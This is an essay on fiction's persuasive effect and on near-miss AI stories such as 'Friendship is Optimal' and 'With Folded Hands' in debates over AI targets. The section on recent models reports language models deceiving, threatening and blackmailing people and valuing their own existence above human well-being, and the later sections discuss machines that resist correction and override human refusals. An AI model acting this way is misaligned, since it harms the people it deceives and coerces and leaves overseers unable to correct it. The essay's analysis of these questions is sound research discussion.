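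Prentice, Gerrig and Daniel Bailis followed this up in 1997 by giving students at Yale and Princeton a story that was set at one of the two universities and contained weak, unsupported claims about the real world. Students were more likely to accept these claims when the story took place at the other university, which suggests that familiarity with the setting made them read more critically. If so, readers would put up very little resistance to stories about alien treaties and uploaded ponies. But when Christian Wheeler, Melanie Green and Timothy Brock repeated the work in 1999, they did not find the difference between settings, though they did find that fiction changed beliefs.

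The effect can also grow over time. In *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time* (Appel and Richter, 2007), 81 people read either a story containing true and false claims about the world or a control story. The false claims had a large effect on beliefs immediately, and a larger one in a group tested two weeks later. People were less certain of their beliefs just after reading, but certainty had returned to normal in the group tested later. Appel and Richter concluded that readers had merged what they read with what they knew about the world. The experiment was small, but it suggests that a reader who sensibly discounts a story at first may rely on it two weeks later.

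These readers may have been reasonable. Novelists usually get background facts right, because they have no reason to invent them and careless errors annoy people. Trusting a novel's description of the layout of Paris works most of the time, but it failed here because the experimenters planted the errors. It is much less reliable to trust claims the plot depends on, such as the incompatibility of men and women in "Failed Utopia #4-2".

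### A murder at the mall

In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000), Green and Brock studied why some readers are more susceptible to stories than others. They measured "transportation", meaning how absorbed a person becomes in a story. Their main text, taken from a bestselling book about dying, describes a psychiatric patient stabbing a little girl to death in a shopping mall. Students read it, then answered questions about how common such attacks are and how much freedom psychiatric patients should have.

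The more absorbed half of the readers gave answers closer to what the story implied. In the largest experiment with this text (274 participants), the two halves differed by about 0.3 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary) on how often stabbings happen, and by about 0.16 on patients' freedom. The difference on patients' freedom was too small to rule out chance in that experiment, but it was statistically significant when Green and Brock combined three experiments.

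In another experiment, Green and Brock asked readers to circle anything in the text that seemed false. The less absorbed readers circled about ten passages on average, and the more absorbed readers about four. This fits the suspicion, which Hanson shared, that a gripping story makes people less critical.

Students who were told that the account of the murder was a short story ended up with about the same beliefs, on most measures, as those who were told it was a newspaper report. In the first experiment, roughly a third couldn't say afterwards which they had been told. In the second, among those who remembered correctly, the account influenced views about patients more when it was presented as a newspaper report. Readers may discount fiction when they keep in mind that it is fiction.

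These comparisons are between more and less absorbed readers, so they don't show how much reading the story changed beliefs compared with not reading it. More absorbed readers might also differ in some other trait that affects their answers. Green and Brock partly addressed this by measuring some students' beliefs weeks in advance, and found that those beliefs didn't predict who would become absorbed. In a final experiment with a different story, they used reading instructions to make people less absorbed, and those people's beliefs moved less in the story's direction.

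One murder, chosen because it was shocking, is almost no evidence of how often people are stabbed, which is a question of fact. How much freedom patients should have is partly a question of value, but anyone who overestimates the danger will want more restrictions even if their values haven't changed.

### How large the effects are overall

Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives on beliefs, attitudes, intentions*, pooled the results of experiments. Across 37 studies with 7,376 people, the correlation between encountering a narrative and holding beliefs that matched it was 0.17. For attitudes it was 0.19, across 40 studies. A correlation of 0.17 equals a difference of about a third of a standard deviation, so the average reader would agree with the story more strongly than about 63 per cent of non-readers. Braddock and Dillard got mixed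 results on whether it mattered that a narrative was fictional.

Other estimates are lower. The meta-analysis *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* covered 25 studies with 9,330 people and found a correlation of only 0.063 between narratives and attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Audio and video stories had a significant effect, but printed ones did not. This weakens the case for applying the larger figures to novellas on a blog, although the health leaflets used in this kind of research also differ greatly from fiction like "Friendship is Optimal".

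*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest recent analysis, combining 77 experiments on film, television and radio, but none on print, published between 2009 and 2020. Audiences' beliefs were 0.32 standard deviations closer to the story's message than those of people who received no message or an unrelated one, and their attitudes were 0.28 closer. Effects measured after a delay were somewhat smaller than immediate ones, but the difference wasn't significant.

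Where people watched or listened seemed to matter more. Effects averaged 0.32 standard deviations in laboratories and 0.11 in field experiments, where the estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero. People at home can look at their phones or argue with what they're watching. They can also choose stories that suit them, so experiments that assign a film at random may not show how a story spreads among its fans.

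Rahmani and colleagues also compared stories made to change minds with stories made mainly to entertain, and found almost identical effects (0.23 and 0.24). The calculations about drafts imply that an audience should discount a story more when its author selected it to persuade, but these figures show no sign that audiences do so. They are weak evidence that audiences ignore an author's motives, because the two kinds of story covered different subjects and viewers may not have known who made them or why.

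Whether stories persuade better than plain argument, as Hanson feared, is less clear. Only 14 of the experiments compared a narrative with a non-narrative message containing the same information. The narratives did slightly better on average, but the difference wasn't significant for any kind of outcome. If stories have a special advantage, it may be that people are willing to sit through them.

### Facts, attitudes and values

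The results for attitudes come closest to the evidence a critic of an alignment target needs, since an attitude is a judgement for or against something. But attitudes often change because beliefs do. Many of the experiments in the 2025 analysis concerned prejudice, and a sitcom that makes viewers friendlier towards Muslims may do so by correcting their beliefs about Muslims, without changing their values.

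In a 2018 study of dystopian fiction included in that analysis, Calvert Jones and Celia Paris reported that people who had just seen or read parts of *The Hunger Games* or a similar story were more willing to say that violent political action could be justified. This moral judgement changed after a short exposure to a fictional tyranny, though it might depend on a factual belief, such as how likely governments are to become tyrannies.

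Stories about machines raise the same difficulty. In 2018, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter found that Americans who had watched more films about frightening armed robots were more opposed to autonomous weapons. Mentioning such films in the survey didn't increase opposition. The films may have changed people's minds, or people who already disliked the idea of armed robots may have watched more of these films. Even if the films increased opposition, viewers could have come to expect malfunctions or to object to machines killing people at all, and only the objection would be a change in values.

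An experiment could separate what a near-miss story leads readers to believe about machines from what it teaches them about their own values. Researchers would give all participants the same list of facts about CelestAI's Equestria and have half of them also read "Friendship is Optimal". They would then ask whether the place would work as described and, separately, whether it would be a good place to live if it did. If the story changed only the answers to the first question, it would have given readers beliefs about machines, true or false, but taught them nothing about their own values.

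## How the stories are used in debates about what AI should optimise

People who argue about AI cite "Friendship is Optimal" both as a warning about badly chosen targets and as a future they would welcome. The story's AI, CelestAI, has a single drive to satisfy everybody's values through friendship and ponies, and the blurb promises that this will be "completely consensual". Uploaded humans live as ponies among friends whom CelestAI has made for them. According to *Varieties of Doom*, a 2025 essay by a LessWrong writer known as JDP, these friends are full people with about the same moral worth as the human they accompany. They exist only to be the perfect supporting cast for that human's life.

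One poster on a forum about the Eldraeverse, a science fiction setting with godlike AIs, recommends the story as a perfect example of what happens when the makers of such an AI get only the tiniest thing wrong. The poster is horrified that CelestAI creates thinking beings to satisfy others. But as TV Tropes notes, some readers miss the warning. One LessWrong commenter would accept CelestAI and wasn't sure that the most likely outcome would be as good. JDP thinks the story's main effect has been to make readers want pony heaven. JDP gives no count of readers, and the report in *MLP* that readers split evenly between seeing a utopia and a dystopia is also only an impression.

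The made-to-order friends are a good counterexample to the principle that an AI should satisfy the values of everyone now alive as fully as possible, and that nothing else matters. Many people value real friendship, so an AI with this target has a reason to create real people to befriend them, even outside the story's pony setting. Anyone who thinks it wrong to make a person for somebody else's benefit must reject the principle, even if the new person is perfectly content.

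JDP uses the story as an illustration, suggesting that CelestAI gives people companions at their own level and lets them forget that it is in control because they would resent spending for ever with a machine that was better than them at everything. JDP thinks CelestAI is probably right about this. The idea is worth considering, but our experience of envy makes it plausible, not the story, since Iceman could have written uploaded humans who didn't mind being outshone.

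Forecasts need more support from outside the story. In a tongue-in-cheek LessWrong exchange, a commenter argued that CelestAI was more likely than a paperclip maximiser because more people would try to build it. That is some reason to think so, though developers don't always build what they intend. JDP also complains that this story and similar writing have taught readers to expect either heaven or hell, with nothing stable in between, and a forecaster who starts from those two outcomes leaves out most of the possibilities.

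### Iceman's second thoughts

In 2023 Iceman published a post called "Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction", which JDP describes as a retraction of the story as futurology. Iceman argued that language models work "nothing like" CelestAI, that they learn human values from text, and that they don't have the kind of utility functions Yudkowsky's theories predicted.

A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, and a utility maximiser chooses whichever action leads to the highest number on average. Iceman wrote CelestAI as a utility maximiser. Developers make a language model by training it to predict the next word in a huge amount of human writing, then training it further to give the kind of answers they want. Nobody has to write down what people value, because the training text already contains so much information about it. A model trained on thousands of novels and divorce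 petitions can predict that Stephen Grass would object to losing his wife and daughter.

Iceman withdrew a forecast about how AI would work, but that doesn't affect judgements about whether CelestAI's world would be good or bad if somebody built it.

Yudkowsky has replied to arguments like Iceman's that he never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people want, and that the hard part is getting it to want the same thing. He compares progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine might well need them, but bearings were never the obstacle. The AI in "Failed Utopia #4-2" understands people but isn't guided by what they want, which suggests that he already thought this in 2009. The story is good evidence of its author's opinions, though not of how AIs behave.

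His critics answer that it matters when an AI comes to understand its developers. In a dispute about what Nick Bostrom had predicted, one commenter on *Varieties of Doom* distinguishes the AI early in training from the superintelligence it later becomes. Developers can't use an AI's understanding to build its goals if it understands them only once it is too powerful to correct. If it understands them while they can still change it, perhaps they can tell it to do what it already knows they mean.

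One sceptic compared this plan to ringing a random telephone number and asking whoever answers what is good. The instruction is short, but nobody thinks it solves the problem. A defender replied that the person who answered would be slower than the AI and wouldn't know the context of the decision, whereas a language model can be part of the system making it. This reply deals with the telephone's practical weaknesses but doesn't explain why the rest of the system would follow the model's advice.

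Better understanding also makes bad goals easier to specify. Suppose training tends to produce the suitable goal with the shortest description, and each extra bit halves a goal's chances. In an invented example, the goal the developers want takes 1,000 bits to describe, and an unwanted goal that produces the same behaviour in training takes 990. The unwanted goal is then 1,024 times as likely. If a better model of the world shortens both descriptions by 980 bits, to 20 and 10, the ratio stays the same. Understanding helps only if it shortens the description of the intended goal by more than it shortens the others.

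### What recent models suggest

Recent evidence supports parts of both positions. Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, discuss reports of language models deceiving, threatening and blackmailing people. The human writing used to train these models includes many explanations of why people object to blackmail, so the reports support Yudkowsky's distinction between knowing and caring. But Sornette and colleagues connect such behaviour with patterns of human interaction that the models have learned. If they are right, a model that threatens someone is behaving like a person under pressure, and is no more like CelestAI than a well-behaved model is.

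Iceman's claim about utility functions looks weaker than it did in 2023. Researchers have since inferred models' preferences from their choices between outcomes, and have reported examples of models valuing their own existence above human well-being, despite training meant to control what they say. But a model can have fairly consistent preferences without reorganising the world to satisfy them.

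Whether future AI systems behave as well as today's language models may depend on how developers train them. *Foom & Doom 2*, an essay from 2025, argues that language models get most of their competence from imitating people, while an AI that worked more like a brain would get all of it from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. If so, the good behaviour of language models might not carry over to such an AI.

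JDP reaches a similar worry by splitting an agent into two parts. One part predicts, as a language model does, and may have picked up kindness from its training data. The other part, which has no kindness of its own, searches for the sequence of actions that best achieves a goal, as a chess program does. The harder it searches, the more it exploits accidental features of how somebody described the goal, until it overrides the kind part. A prediction system with a detailed model of friendship could therefore end up serving a search for something ridiculous.

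JDP nevertheless doubts that the first very capable AIs will be paperclip maximisers, partly because different models seem to learn similar ways of representing the world. Models with similar knowledge could still have very different goals, and JDP calls Iceman's retraction premature. Optimists accept that training agents for long tasks will make them more like optimisers, but expect the change to be too small to undo what the models have learned from people.

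Iceman was right that the language models of 2023 were nothing like CelestAI. That doesn't rule out a system more like CelestAI later, since developers can put a language model inside an agent and train the agent to achieve results. Learning how far that training would change the agent's goals requires studying AI systems rather than the story.

### The argument without the ponies

One LessWrong commenter claimed that much writing about AI doom amounts to fan fiction, because so many people came to the subject through "Friendship is Optimal" and Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel. Another replied that this was clearly false, and a third, who is worried about AI, had deliberately never read the Harry Potter novel. The first commenter then offered to weaken the claim. People can find a sound argument in a silly story, so it is more useful to ask whether the argument holds up without the story.

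The worry behind near-miss stories can also be stated without a story. Yudkowsky calls human value "fragile", meaning that a future could lose nearly all its worth by lacking just one thing. Without boredom, people might replay a single excellent experience for ever. Without the desire for contact with reality, they might all live in experience machines. Without consciousness, nobody would be there to enjoy the result.

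Carlsmith looked for a general argument behind these examples. The closest he found was "extremal Goodhart", a version of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Among the options people normally consider, a slightly wrong target and the right one tend to rise and fall together.
2. An extreme optimiser searches a much larger range of options.
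3. Across that larger range, the two targets no longer go together.
4. So when a world has the highest possible score on the wrong target, that tells us nothing about its score on the right one. We should expect it to be about as good as a world picked at random.

Most arrangements of matter are worthless, so a world picked at random would probably be worthless too. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument conclusive, because someone still has to explain when and why the two targets diverge.

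Suppose two targets never differ by more than 10 points on any possible world. If the highest score any world gets on the wrong target is a million, the world with that score must get at least 999,990 on the right target, and no other world can score more than 20 points higher on the right one. A machine optimising the wrong target therefore can't do much damage, however hard it searches. The danger arises when the gap between the targets can keep growing. This may be true of happiness, if a machine could go on raising it with drugs or electrodes long after everything else people care about had gone.

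A story can suggest where such a gap might open, as "Friendship is Optimal" does with its manufactured friends. The story also raises a doubt about the fourth step. CelestAI's target is slightly wrong, yet the world it creates is nothing like a random arrangement of matter, and many readers prefer it to the present. Iceman made that world attractive on purpose, so the story is not evidence about real optimisers, but it does show that a slightly wrong target doesn't by definition produce a worthless world.

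The kind of mistake may matter here. Carlsmith mentions the AI researcher Katja Grace's point that Yudkowsky's examples are rather specific ways of being slightly wrong. Each deletes something important. Iceman's machine instead adds an unnecessary requirement, and anyone who can put up with being a pony may keep most of the other things that matter.

Carlsmith is more troubled by what the fragility argument implies about people. Some of his friends would be happy with endlessly repeated bliss or life in an experience machine. If small differences in values ruin everything under extreme optimisation, those friends are as dangerous to Yudkowsky's future as a paperclip maximiser. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. They agree about most everyday questions, but with unlimited power,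 classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians might empty it.

Scott Alexander compares different sets of values to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. The lines follow the same route between Balboa Park and West Oakland, so it doesn't matter which one you take, but beyond that they end up on opposite sides of the map. Taken far enough, the argument implies that each of us should trust nobody with the future except ourselves, and only as we are now.

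Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion. He thinks a great many people would create a far better future than one full of paperclips, and that if the argument fails for differences between humans, it may also give less reason to fear some AIs. But he wants a reason why the argument should apply to AIs and not to people, and he doesn't think hoping that everyone would agree after enough reflection is a reason.

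Readers' reactions to "Friendship is Optimal" illustrate his worry. After reading the same description of its world, some would emigrate there and others are appalled. If they would still disagree after long reflection, then "human values" is not a single target that an AI could get exactly right. The story brings out this disagreement more easily than the abstract argument does, because readers have a particular world to judge.

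### Seven memoirs of humans who serve ants

Some questions about what AI should optimise are hard to ask without fiction. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer wanted to discuss a superintelligent AI with options no human could imagine, so he couldn't give an example of those options. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* (2025), he instead asks what would happen if ants had somehow got humans to serve them, and answers with seven short memoirs by the humans.

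| Memoir | What the humans may do | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Build bridges and kill anteaters | Ants die in large numbers, and the humans have never studied disease |
| 2 | Whatever earns them the satisfaction of killing anteaters | They farm anteaters and release them beside the colonies |
| 3 | Study freely, but help only in the old ways | They identify a deadly fungus while the colonies collapse |
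| 4 | Tell the ants what they learn, but not intervene | The ants can't understand infectious disease |
| 5 | Act on their knowledge in ways ants would recognise | They turn infected ants away but can't use an antifungal |
| 6 | Anything that leaves the ants' sacred things alone | They colonise space to protect ant hills that may never change or leave Earth |
| 7 | Work out what ants would want if they understood everything | A divided council has some ants sent off at nearly the speed of light |

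Conitzer assumes that each kind of alignment is technically possible and asks only whether the ants should want it, judged by their own concepts. The stories are not forecasts, and he calls the memoirs a literary device. He doesn't claim to have covered every approach, and he asks readers to tell him about any mistaken detail that would change the implications.

Unlike most longer near-miss stories, the memoirs also keep the threats the same, from the third to the fifth, while the humans' permissions change, so a reader can see which restriction causes the trouble. But Conitzer chose the fungus, and if anteaters had been the only serious threat, the simple helpers in the first memoir would have been a great success. He could fairly answer that something unforeseen will turn up sooner or later, but the reader has to supply that premise.

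The seventh memoir is the most relevant to choosing a target, because its council tries to work out what ants would want if they knew more, roughly as Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 for people. Conitzer doubts that this question has an answer, since an ant that understood relativity would no longer be much like an ant. The council might instead maximise pleasure minus pain, but he objects that this would reflect the council's opinion of what is good for ants rather than anything the ants had asked for. Someone who believes that happiness is good for every creature, whatever the creature thinks, may not mind. Conitzer recognises this disagreement and says that people who believe in objective moral facts have more reason to leave decisions to a superintelligence.

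Conitzer concludes only that either many current alignment methods are inadequate for an AI as far above us as we are above ants, or the researchers working on them have a less powerful AI in mind. He finds the second explanation reasonable, because weaker systems could also be catastrophic. He also allows that some of the ants' fates might be good enough.

### The robots who argued about humans

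Yudkowsky's "On Fleshling Safety" (2025) also reverses the usual positions, and it caused a sharper argument about method. Two robots, Klurl and Trapaucius, debate whether their kind has anything to fear from humans, whom they call "fleshlings". Trapaucius expects the fleshlings to be "korrigible", or willing to accept correction, because he thinks that is the simplest and most natural way for a mind to work. Klurl replies that Trapaucius can't rule out all the other ways a mind could turn out, and lists some. Many of Klurl's examples prove correct when the robots reach the planet, because Yudkowsky took them from real humans.

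One critic accused Yudkowsky of generalising from fictional evidence. The critic argued that Klurl has no good grounds within the story for his specific guesses about humans, but seems wise because readers know how humans turned out. The critic wrote a parody in which one character fears that a random number generator will produce 8,888,888,888, and another gives increasingly foolish reasons why it won't. The generator then produces that number, and the worrier is treated as having won the debate, though nothing supported the worry.

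A defender thought the critic had this backwards, because Klurl's examples are real and so are the one kind of example that isn't fictional evidence. In the defender's view, whether a plot is fair depends on how well it represents the world. A story in which a character takes a woodworking class and then builds a table is fair, but one in which a character prays and then wins the lottery is a cheat, because most people who pray for that don't win. The defender added that Klurl never claims to know what the fleshlings will be like and argues only that Trapaucius is too confident.

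The defender is right that if Trapaucius says minds are naturally korrigible, actual humans are a fair counterexample, which would work just as well in an essay. But the critic is right that the plot also influences readers beyond this argument. Klurl keeps guessing correctly, so readers are likely to trust the pessimist's predictions too, although the author arranged every success. The defender conceded that some readers might get this impression, but thought it hard to avoid without causing another problem.

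Another commenter pointed out that Trapaucius, the optimist in the dialogue, defends the wrong position. People who think that today's language models accept correction reasonably well usually say that developers trained these models to follow instructions and that the training worked well enough. They don't usually claim that any mind would accept correction. Since the position Trapaucius defends is weaker than theirs, the dialogue can't refute their view by refuting his.

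### Reading AI into *Pluribus*

Critics have also read Vince Gilligan's television series *Pluribus* as a story about AI, though he wasn't writing about it. In the series, a virus built from instructions in a radio signal joins nearly everyone on Earth into one contented mind. According to Northeastern University's *In Apple TV’s ‘Pluribus,’ the biggest ethical dilemmas ‘are our fault’*, this mind seems to have only one goal, to look after the few people the virus didn't affect. One of them, the novelist Carol Sturka, wants none of it.

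In The Hastings Center's *The Benign Zombies of Pluribus*, the bioethicist Jonathan Moreno asks whether the series' new world, which has no war, violence, racism or sexism, is worth the loss of personal uniqueness. He suspects Gilligan is commenting on the internet. TechRadar's *I write about AI for a living* describes the series as a warning about a superintelligent entity taking over the planet, and says AI is slowly doing this already.

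Gilligan has said that he wasn't thinking about AI, because he came up with the series eight or ten years earlier. The comparison can still be useful, but the resemblance can't be a forecast by Gilligan. In Sojourners' *‘Pluribus’ Turns Happiness Into a Virus, and Peace Into a Problem*, executive producer Allison Tatlock says that viewers are debating what the series is about, and the article treats the variety of themes as deliberate. A story that fits the internet, AI and careless reading equally well would seem to fit AI whether or not AI was dangerous, so the fit is little evidence of danger.

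Carol makes a similar mistake when she treats old films as precedents. QOSHE's *In Defense of the Hive Mind* (2026) quotes her telling the other survivors about "pod people", the alien replacements in a 1955 novel. "We've all seen this movie," she says, and it doesn't end well. The essay disagrees with her and defends the hive.

A LessWrong reviewer made better use of the series, as an illustration. The joined mind has every scientist's knowledge but no superhuman intelligence, and it still finds some research difficult. It agrees to nearly anything the survivors ask, but it won't stop looking for a way to absorb them. The reviewer thought this could help people picture an AI that was no cleverer than the best humans and very obliging, but unwilling to give up one goal. The idea makes sense without the virus, so it doesn't matter that Gilligan had something else in mind.

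### Writing better futures

If near-miss stories give people a lopsided set of examples, one remedy is to collect descriptions of good futures as well. In 2026, a LessWrong writer proposed UtopiaBench, a ranking of written scenarios. The writer wanted futures that were good, specific and plausible, and thought that describing a future can help bring it about. AI safety researchers had written many detailed accounts of disaster but had no shared picture of success.

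In the first version, the language model Claude Opus 4.5 compares scenarios on each of the three qualities, and the site turns the results into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. Human visitors can vote too. The early leader was "Machines of Loving Grace", a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The site's inventor didn't think the essay was a great vision of utopia and said that neither the entries nor the AI's voting was very good yet.

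One commenter wanted to exclude Amodei's essay because it describes a world after people have solved the hard problems but doesn't explain how they did it. The commenter suggested requiring dates, which would make the gap obvious in a scenario that jumps to universal prosperity in 2035. Another commenter strongly disagreed, arguing that a vision can help us plan even without a route if it convinces us that one plausible future is better than another. Both were right about different uses, since a forecast needs to explain the route, while a judgement about where to go needs a clear comparison.

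A third commenter objected to detailed utopias in general, saying that authors fill them with games, friendships and adventures, and then assume that the best future must contain such things. The commenter argued that if technology could alter what people find rewarding, the best future would be minds sitting still and feeling unimaginable bliss until the end of the universe, but that nobody writes that story because it would be dull to read.

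The commenter assumes that only bliss matters, which many readers of near-miss stories deny, but the point about selection doesn't depend on that assumption. Authors have a reason to prefer lively futures whether or not those are the best ones, just as authors of dystopias have a reason to prefer horrifying ones, so adding cheerful stories to the collection won't cancel the bias of the gloomy ones. Readers could end up choosing between an exciting utopia and a terrible one, with no idea what to think about a quiet world where people are very happy.

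Better questions might help more than extra stories. One suggestion for UtopiaBench was to have the AI judge each society without knowing which of its members it would be. Human readers could judge CelestAI's Equestria the same way, and would have to consider that they might be one of the friends CelestAI makes to order.

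## Tests to run before citing a story

Philosophers who argue from imagined cases have developed checks for them, and a critic can run the same checks on a near-miss story before citing it. Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" is a good story to try them on. Its machines, the humanoids, follow a nine-word directive, "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm", and the people who live under it explain exactly what they dislike.

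### What the humanoids do

The story first appeared in *Astounding Science Fiction* (1947). The humanoids open a shop in Underhill's town and offer everyone a free trial. When one of them asks Underhill to sign over his property, he says he would rather run his own business and take care of himself. It replies that this is impossible under the directive. Another stops him after he drives through a red light and tells him driving is too dangerous for human beings. It says every car will soon have a humanoid driver, and nobody will need the police once every human being is "completely supervised".

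The humanoids then rebuild Underhill's house with doors he can't open. They take away his son's darts and tell Underhill they will have to remove the tools from his workshop. When he says bitterly that he supposes they will supply wooden blocks, a humanoid explains that wood is dangerously hard and offers plastic ones.

Underhill's lodger, Sledge, invented the humanoids and has been running from them for decades. Midway through the story, reprinted in Sam Moskowitz's *Doorway Into Time*, Sledge describes what they did to his planet. They banned most active sports, and forbade science because laboratories can produce dangerous things. They rationed alcohol, supervised sex and kept anything lethal out of reach. People could play cards or walk in the park while a humanoid watched. Sledge thought this futility was worse than war or death.

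Sledge had noticed nothing wrong until a man broke into his office and tried to shoot him. The humanoids overpowered the man and operated on his brain. Afterwards the man grinned, couldn't remember the attack, and kept whispering that he liked the humanoids and was happy. Sledge learned that they had used surgery, drugs or hypnosis on many others. He tried to change the directive so that people could take risks, but he had built the machines to stop anyone from changing it, and they stopped him too. Writing Atlas' *With Folded Hands* summarises the last part, in which Sledge submits to treatment himself and comes to blame his old beliefs on a brain tumour.

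In interviews published as *An Interview with Jack Williamson* (McCaffery, 1991), Williamson said that he starts with an abstract theme and builds a story to express it. He wrote this story just after the Second World War, with the atomic bomb on people's minds, and its theme was that technology created with the best intentions might be disastrous in the long run. Much later, he decided that the story's emotion came from his early childhood on a remote Mexican ranch, where his frightened mother kept him in his crib too long. Neither a warning about technology in general nor one about smothering care is specific to one alignment target, so a critic who cites the story against a particular target has to show that the target causes the damage.

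### Turning the knobs

Dennett advises treating an intuition pump as a device with knobs, and turning each knob to see whether the same intuition still comes out. He credits the idea to Douglas Hofstadter, who tried it on Searle's Chinese room in *The Mind's I* (1981), which Hofstadter and Dennett edited. Hofstadter's knobs included the material of the simulation, the size of the person running it, and the speed at which that person works. Searle had chosen paper, an ordinary human being and a very slow pace. Someone who imagines the work going billions of times faster may feel less sure that nothing in the room understands Chinese, which would mean that the slow pace produced some of their original certainty.

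Each of the following versions of "With Folded Hands" starts from the original and changes one feature.

The first test is to imagine the story without the surgery, drugs and hypnosis. The man who tried to shoot Sledge goes home under guard, still furious. The story loses its most frightening scene but keeps the bans, the surveillance and the boredom. The humanoids can no longer claim to have made everyone happy, because they can't cheer up the people who hate them. Someone who thinks only happiness matters would condemn this version at once, but would find the original harder to judge because the patients may really be happy.

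Another version of the story restores the surgery but lets people refuse the humanoids. A humanoid goes away when someone tells it to, and stays away until somebody calls it. Most of the surgery then disappears as well, because the humanoids mainly operate on people who resist them. Underhill keeps his tools but still loses his business, since his customers prefer humanoids and one of his salesmen has stopped working after getting one. He has the same serious complaint as anyone whose trade a better machine has taken over, but it doesn't show that the machine has the wrong goal. The right to refuse would also need limits. Underhill endangers other people when he runs a red light, and most readers already accept that the police may stop him.

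Letting people leave has a different effect. In the original, the humanoids are spreading to every inhabited planet. Suppose they keep all their rules in Underhill's town but promise never to land on certain other planets, and will take anyone there who asks. Adults who stay have then accepted the rules, much as a monk accepts the rules of a monastery. Children haven't, and after growing up with plastic blocks they might not cope anywhere else. This version also keeps the surgery, which can remove a person's wish to leave, so the right to leave isn't worth much.

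The next version removes the futility that Sledge complains about. The humanoids still allow no refusals, but they make life more interesting. They build laboratories where explosions hurt nobody, hang invisible nets under the cliffs, and keep quiet about answers that people would enjoy finding for themselves. Sledge says that the humanoids are "not creative", which may be why they offer nothing better than plastic blocks. If so, much of the dullness is an added detail, because a duty to protect people doesn't require unimaginative machines. But some of it may be entailed, because a machine that cares only about preventing harm has no reason to make life interesting. Without the dullness, the remaining objection is that people live well only by the humanoids' permission, so readers who no longer object to this version were probably objecting to boredom.

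The last test is to suppose that Sledge could change the directive. He would have let people risk their lives and take the consequences, which would have ended the worst of the trouble. A reader could still object that one man was deciding for everybody. Sledge had made the directive unchangeable because his discovery had led to a war that ruined his planet, and he no longer trusted people. If nobody can correct a machine, any mistake in its goal becomes permanent. The story may therefore be a better argument against machines that resist correction than against any particular goal.

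Nobody seems to have tested these versions on groups of readers. The right to refuse would probably change the most minds, because it removes most of the coercion and leaves a problem people already know from ordinary automation.

### Whose orders do the humanoids obey?

Williamson's humanoids put guarding people above obeying them, even though "obey" comes before "guard" in their directive. That word order makes the story look like evidence against obedient machines. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants*, an essay comparing the humanoids with Asimov's robots, points out that both follow the same basic rules. Asimov's laws explicitly put preventing harm above obedience, while Williamson leaves readers to infer the order from how the humanoids behave.

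The more things a machine counts as harmful, the fewer orders it can safely follow. If even a wooden block counts, it can follow hardly any. A machine that overrides every refusal its owner cares about is not pursuing what people who want obedient AI mean by obedience.

People who want an obedient AI usually want it to follow current instructions, including an instruction to stop. The humanoids obey Sledge only in the sense that they follow the order he gave when he built them, and they reject his later ones. Sledge avoided building a machine that follows current instructions because politicians and soldiers had wanted mechanicals without restrictions for their own military schemes. This part of the story is a small argument against pure obedience, whereas Underhill's troubles come from the humanoids obeying too little.

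The story tests protection from harm as a target, with the machine deciding what is harmful and nobody allowed to decline. It is weak evidence against satisfying people's preferences, since the humanoids frustrate nearly every preference Underhill has and satisfy their patients' preferences only if wishes produced by surgery count. Stoddard wrote about the story for the Libertarian Futurist Society, which gave it a Hall of Fame award in 2018 as a notable pro-freedom work. The altered versions support that reading better than one about happiness.

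### Internal and external validity

The philosopher James Wilson borrowed another pair of checks from experimental science in "Internal and External Validity in Thought Experiments" (2016). A clinical trial has internal validity if the treatment caused the result, rather than, say, one group starting out healthier. It has external validity if the result also holds for patients outside the trial. Wilson considers an imagined case in ethics internally valid if readers can judge it confidently and without bias, and externally valid if their judgement also holds for the other cases they care about.

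It is hard to isolate one factor and still learn about the cases people actually face. Doctors may exclude people with several illnesses from a trial to see clearly what a drug does, but then find that most people who need the drug have several illnesses. Philosophers face the same difficulty when they strip a moral problem down to a few sentences.

"With Folded Hands" has weak internal validity because it changes so much at once and because it follows Underhill, who sells rival machines and is struggling to pay his debts. Readers therefore meet the humanoids through a man they are about to ruin. The people with the most to gain appear mainly in a sales booklet, whose pictures show a woman stooping over a stove, typing wearily and toiling at an industrial machine, then resting, lying on a beach and dancing while humanoids do the work. If Williamson had made that factory worker his main character,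 readers might have welcomed the humanoids for much longer.

To check external validity, a critic can list the differences between the humanoids and the real case, and ask which would change the verdict. An app that keeps reminding people to exercise has little in common with the humanoids, because its owner can delete it. Nursing homes are much more like them. To prevent falls and wandering, staff have locked doors, watched residents all day, and sometimes tied them to chairs or sedated them. In 1972 Robert Perske, who worked with people with intellectual disabilities, argued that too much protection takes away the "dignity of risk". A 1987 US law gave nursing home residents the right to be free from restraints used for discipline or convenience. Someone arguing against overprotective machines could learn more from these homes than from Williamson's story, because researchers can count the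 falls and ask the residents what they minded.

### Would less protection be better?

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, set out to detect status quo bias in judgements about changing human life. They imagine a safe and affordable way of raising intelligence, which many people think would do more harm than good. The reversal test goes like this:

1. Someone thinks that increasing a certain quantity would have bad consequences overall.
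2. Ask whether decreasing it would be good.
3. If they think that would be bad too, they are saying that any small change from the present level would make things worse.
4. Few points on a scale are like that, so they should explain why we happen to be at one of them. If they can't, status quo bias is a likely explanation.

Bostrom and Ord find an example in a report by the President's Council on Bioethics. The Council worried that much longer lives might be worth less, but said it wouldn't want shorter ones. It denied that the present lifespan was ideal, but didn't discuss the question further.

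Some people can meet the challenge. Evolution has probably kept the human heart close to the best size for the body. The disruption from a change can also outweigh its benefits. If everyone grew four inches taller, they would need new clothes and vehicles for no obvious benefit.

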